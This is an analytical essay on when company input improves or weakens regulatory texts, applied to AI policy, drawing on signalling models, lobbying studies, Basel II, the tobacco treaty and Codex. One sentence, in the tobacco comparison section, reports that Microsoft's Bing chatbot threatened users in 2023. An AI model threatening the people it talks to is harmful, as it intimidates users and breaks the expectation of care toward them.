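When the company's bias is *b* = 0.1, even one crude distinction reduces the drafters' average squared error by 63% compared with knowing nothing. This is an upper limit, because the model also has an outcome in which the drafters ignore everything the company says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. The harder problem in practice is that drafters rarely know how large a company's bias is.

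### Rival advisers and checkable claims

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes a decision-maker who hears in turn from two advisers who know the same facts. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker learns no more than from the less biased one alone. By this reasoning, drafters would learn no more from ten developers who all want a longer deadline than from the most moderate of them. Companies may have different data, so the result applies best to arguments they share.

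Advisers with opposite biases are more useful. Suppose the true need is four months. A safety group that wants a shorter deadline speaks first, and the company from the example replies. The drafters will overrule the group only if the company proposes a deadline at least two months longer than the group's.

- If the group truthfully says four months, the company could get six. It would like five, so six is no better for it than four, and it agrees with the group.
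- If the group says three months, the company can object and get exactly the five it wants. The group ends up with a longer deadline than if it had told the truth.

In this arrangement the drafters learn the exact answer whenever it is below 1 − 2*b*, which is eight months in the example. Even a company with a bias of 0.25, which could say nothing credible alone, helps reveal every value up to five months. But if both advisers have a bias of 0.5 or more, the drafters learn nothing. An extreme adviser is useful only if a more moderate one speaks second. According to the published version of *A model of expertise* (2001), a longer debate that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

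The model assumes that the rival knows as much as the company and that everyone knows which side each adviser is on. A consumer group that has never had access to an AI model does not meet the first condition, even if it is invited to the meeting. The second condition fails when a consultant hides a client's name. Where minutes are missing, as for the provider workshops, rebuttal is impossible.

When drafters can check a company's claims, the company can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of this kind to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A company with good evidence will show it, so drafters can treat silence as a bad sign. The company with the next-best evidence then also gains by showing it, and so on for companies with weaker evidence. This works only if the drafters know that the evidence exists. A developer that has never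 measured how long a test takes has nothing to show, and outsiders may be unable to tell it apart from one that is hiding the result.

### Statistical studies of influence

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version, which makes influence easier to study. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on some 30 rules issued between 1994 and 2001. The agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency towards other commenters. Because the study compares requests with outcomes, it cannot show that the comments caused the changes.

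Later studies make the effect of comments less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court. An official's mention of a comment is therefore poor evidence that the comment had an effect.

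Fan and Yao, in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), used a method close to a clause-by-clause comparison of drafts. They matched 70,075 comments on 36 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings to the obligations they addressed, then checked whether the agency kept, revised or dropped each obligation. Tran and colleagues list this among the computational studies that found at best weak links between requests and final rules, though a link that is weak on average could still be strong for a few important clauses.

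Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covered 56 European Commission proposals and the submissions of 2,696 interest groups. Klüver used word frequencies to place each submission and each version of a proposal on a scale, then checked which groups the final proposal had moved towards. A group's success depended on the whole coalition on its side of an issue. Coalitions did better if they supplied more information and had more citizen support and economic power, and business groups had no general advantage over others. Word frequencies are better suited to measuring broad positions than fine wording, and would barely change if "where appropriate" were added to a text.

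In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall compared what interest groups wanted with what they got on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. They found that business often lost and was less successful on average than citizen groups, though it did better when there was little conflict. They argue this is because the Commission and Parliament generally wanted more regulation, while business was defending the status quo. By this measure, a company that turns a very strict proposal into a moderately strict law still counts as having lost, even if its lobbying had a large effect.

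The American and European results are compatible if business does better over technical details than in open political disputes. The AI Act was disputed in public, and companies failed to prevent binding duties on general-purpose models. The Code was drafted more like American rules, with officials and experts settling details that few voters followed. The comparison suggests looking for business influence in technical drafting, but the studies differ too much in method and period to prove that it is greater there.

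### Studies of AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, asking which channels companies used to influence American policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviewees gave the White House commitments and Anthropic's safety framework as examples of agenda-setting, and both later shaped international texts.

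Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that keep competitors out, which came up in only three interviews. Only one interviewee mentioned companies deliberately slowing standards bodies.

These counts measure what experts thought, not how much companies influenced policy. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. They interviewed nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before the drafting of the Code and the American government's campaign against European rules.

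Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US proposed rules and requests for input on AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual firms, so firms may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

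The researchers found no reliable difference in how much businesses and others cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do it more. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, of which 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that these results give little support to the idea that public comments alone let companies overwhelm regulators with information. That is a fair conclusion from citation counts, but the counts miss the knowledge drafters most need from companies. An engineer who reports that a test took six weeks may have no publication to cite. The study also excludes private meetings, and it could not test influence because many of the requests have not led to a rule.

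### Banks' own risk models in Basel II

The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors, sets international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its first agreement, in 1988, treated almost all loans to companies as equally risky. Banks correctly objected that a loan to a stable company needed as much capital as a loan to a failing one, and supervisors agreed that the rule matched capital poorly to risk.

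Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, had lobbied for this approach. When American supervisors tested the new rules on 26 institutions, the minimum capital required fell by 15.5% overall, and by 26% for the median institution.

Ranjit Lall's *From failure to failure* (2012) attributes this result to large banks that reached the regulators early. Kevin Young disagrees in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012). He found that banks had excellent access to the committee but it often turned them down. For instance, it did not let banks calculate their capital entirely with their own models of a whole loan portfolio. Both accounts can be partly right, since regulators may reject the most ambitious request and still adopt a rule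 that gives banks too much freedom.

Later evidence supports the concern about freedom. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual German loans and found that banks systematically reported too little risk, and that banks with more to gain from underreporting did it more. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. In 2017 the committee limited the benefit of internal models by requiring total risk estimates to be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

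Basel II shows that companies can win a change that both corrects a real mistake and weakens the rule. The closest parallel in AI is the safety framework, in which a developer sets its own thresholds. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with thousands of actual defaults, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so officials would find it harder to notice a developer that consistently underestimates its risks. A bank can also show regulators its models without making them less useful commercially, whereas a developer may have to reveal valuable secrets to let an outsider check its work.

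### The tobacco treaty's barrier

The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty treats industry input as a threat. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted by the treaty's members in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and openly.

Under Article 10 of the treaty, governments must require manufacturers to disclose what their products contain and emit. Officials can therefore demand facts from a company without giving it a part in writing the rules. The AI Office has a similar option now that it can order providers to hand over documents.

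The barrier has not ended lobbying. The EU is a party to the treaty, but in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance* (2014), Costa and colleagues compared drafts of its tobacco directive with submissions from both sides and found that the text had moved towards the industry's position. The study shows that industry can still influence a text despite a formal barrier, but it doesn't show how much weaker the directive would have been without one.

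*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likens the AI industry to the tobacco industry. It compares a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress, which opposed action on tobacco without better evidence, with a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a Californian AI bill. It also points out that AI companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Similar arguments do not prove similar motives, and the paper acknowledges that people who call for more evidence on AI are a varied group.

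The case for excluding AI companies is weaker than the case for excluding tobacco companies. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, while AI models have many valuable uses. Health researchers could also study smoking without the industry's help, but outsiders cannot fully test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

### Industry delegates and food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, sets international food standards. Governments make the decisions, but their delegations may include company employees. *Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993) counted participants in meetings from 1989 to 1991 and found that about a quarter came from industry and 1% from public interest groups. The standards became more important in 1995, when world trade rules made them a benchmark for judging national food laws.

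Codex separates assessing what is safe from deciding what to allow, which AI texts often combine. For food additives and animal drugs, a committee of scientists first estimates how much people can safely consume, and government delegates then decide on the limit. In 2012 the delegates voted 69 to 67 to allow small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The scientists had found a safe level, but the EU and others still opposed the drug, partly over questions that toxicology could not settle.

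The drug's makers and meat exporters got the result they wanted from the vote, but governments with export industries wanted it too. We can therefore infer little about who caused the result from the number of industry delegates, just as we can't tell who wrote a clause from the disputed company share of JTC 21. Separating science from policy in the same way would be harder for AI. Toxicologists have established ways to estimate a safe dose, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

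### When input improves a text and when it weakens one

Four conditions make company input more likely to improve accuracy. None guarantees it, and the evidence for them varies.

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| Drafters can check the claim | Strong in theory, with good indirect evidence from banking |
| Rivals know enough to contradict it | Strong in theory, limited in practice |
| Comments and drafters' reasons are public | Moderate in theory, weak in practice |
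| Drafters are free to refuse | Moderate, from case studies |

The most consistent evidence concerns whether regulators can check what businesses tell them. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. In the German bank case, by contrast, the regulator relied on figures it could not easily verify. Drafters can check an AI developer's claim that a test takes six weeks if the company provides its records, but they mostly cannot check a claim that the test would harm innovation.

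The case for consulting rival advisers rests largely on Krishna and Morgan's model, which assumes that advisers are fully informed. Klüver's finding that the balance between coalitions matters is consistent with their result, but Klüver measured influence rather than accuracy. Publishing comments probably helps mainly by letting rivals respond to them. The Basel Committee published the comments on its drafts, but most comments came from the financial industry, and publication did not prevent the problem with internal models.

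The Basel Committee's freedom to refuse banks helped it turn down their more ambitious requests. Drafters of voluntary AI texts are less free to refuse a company when they need its signature, but no study has compared otherwise similar texts written with and without that need.

Business input is more likely to weaken a text when companies will measure their own compliance. The best evidence comes from the Basel II banking rules, because researchers could compare banks' estimates with later losses. Input is also more likely to weaken a text when it concerns how much risk the public should accept, because companies have no special expertise in that. No study has tested this second condition directly.

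Another risk is that companies influence a text early, when no one opposes them. Interviews by Wei and colleagues support this, as does a survey of companies about international standards that Büthe and Mattli report in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). Companies did better when their national standards bodies gave them timely information and represented them effectively. Both studies rely on self-reports, so the support is moderate at best.

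Business does well on technical subjects that get little public attention, but this evidence is harder to interpret. There may have been nobody there to stop business from weakening the rules, or a request may have met no opposition because it corrected an obvious mistake. Statistical studies usually count both as business success.
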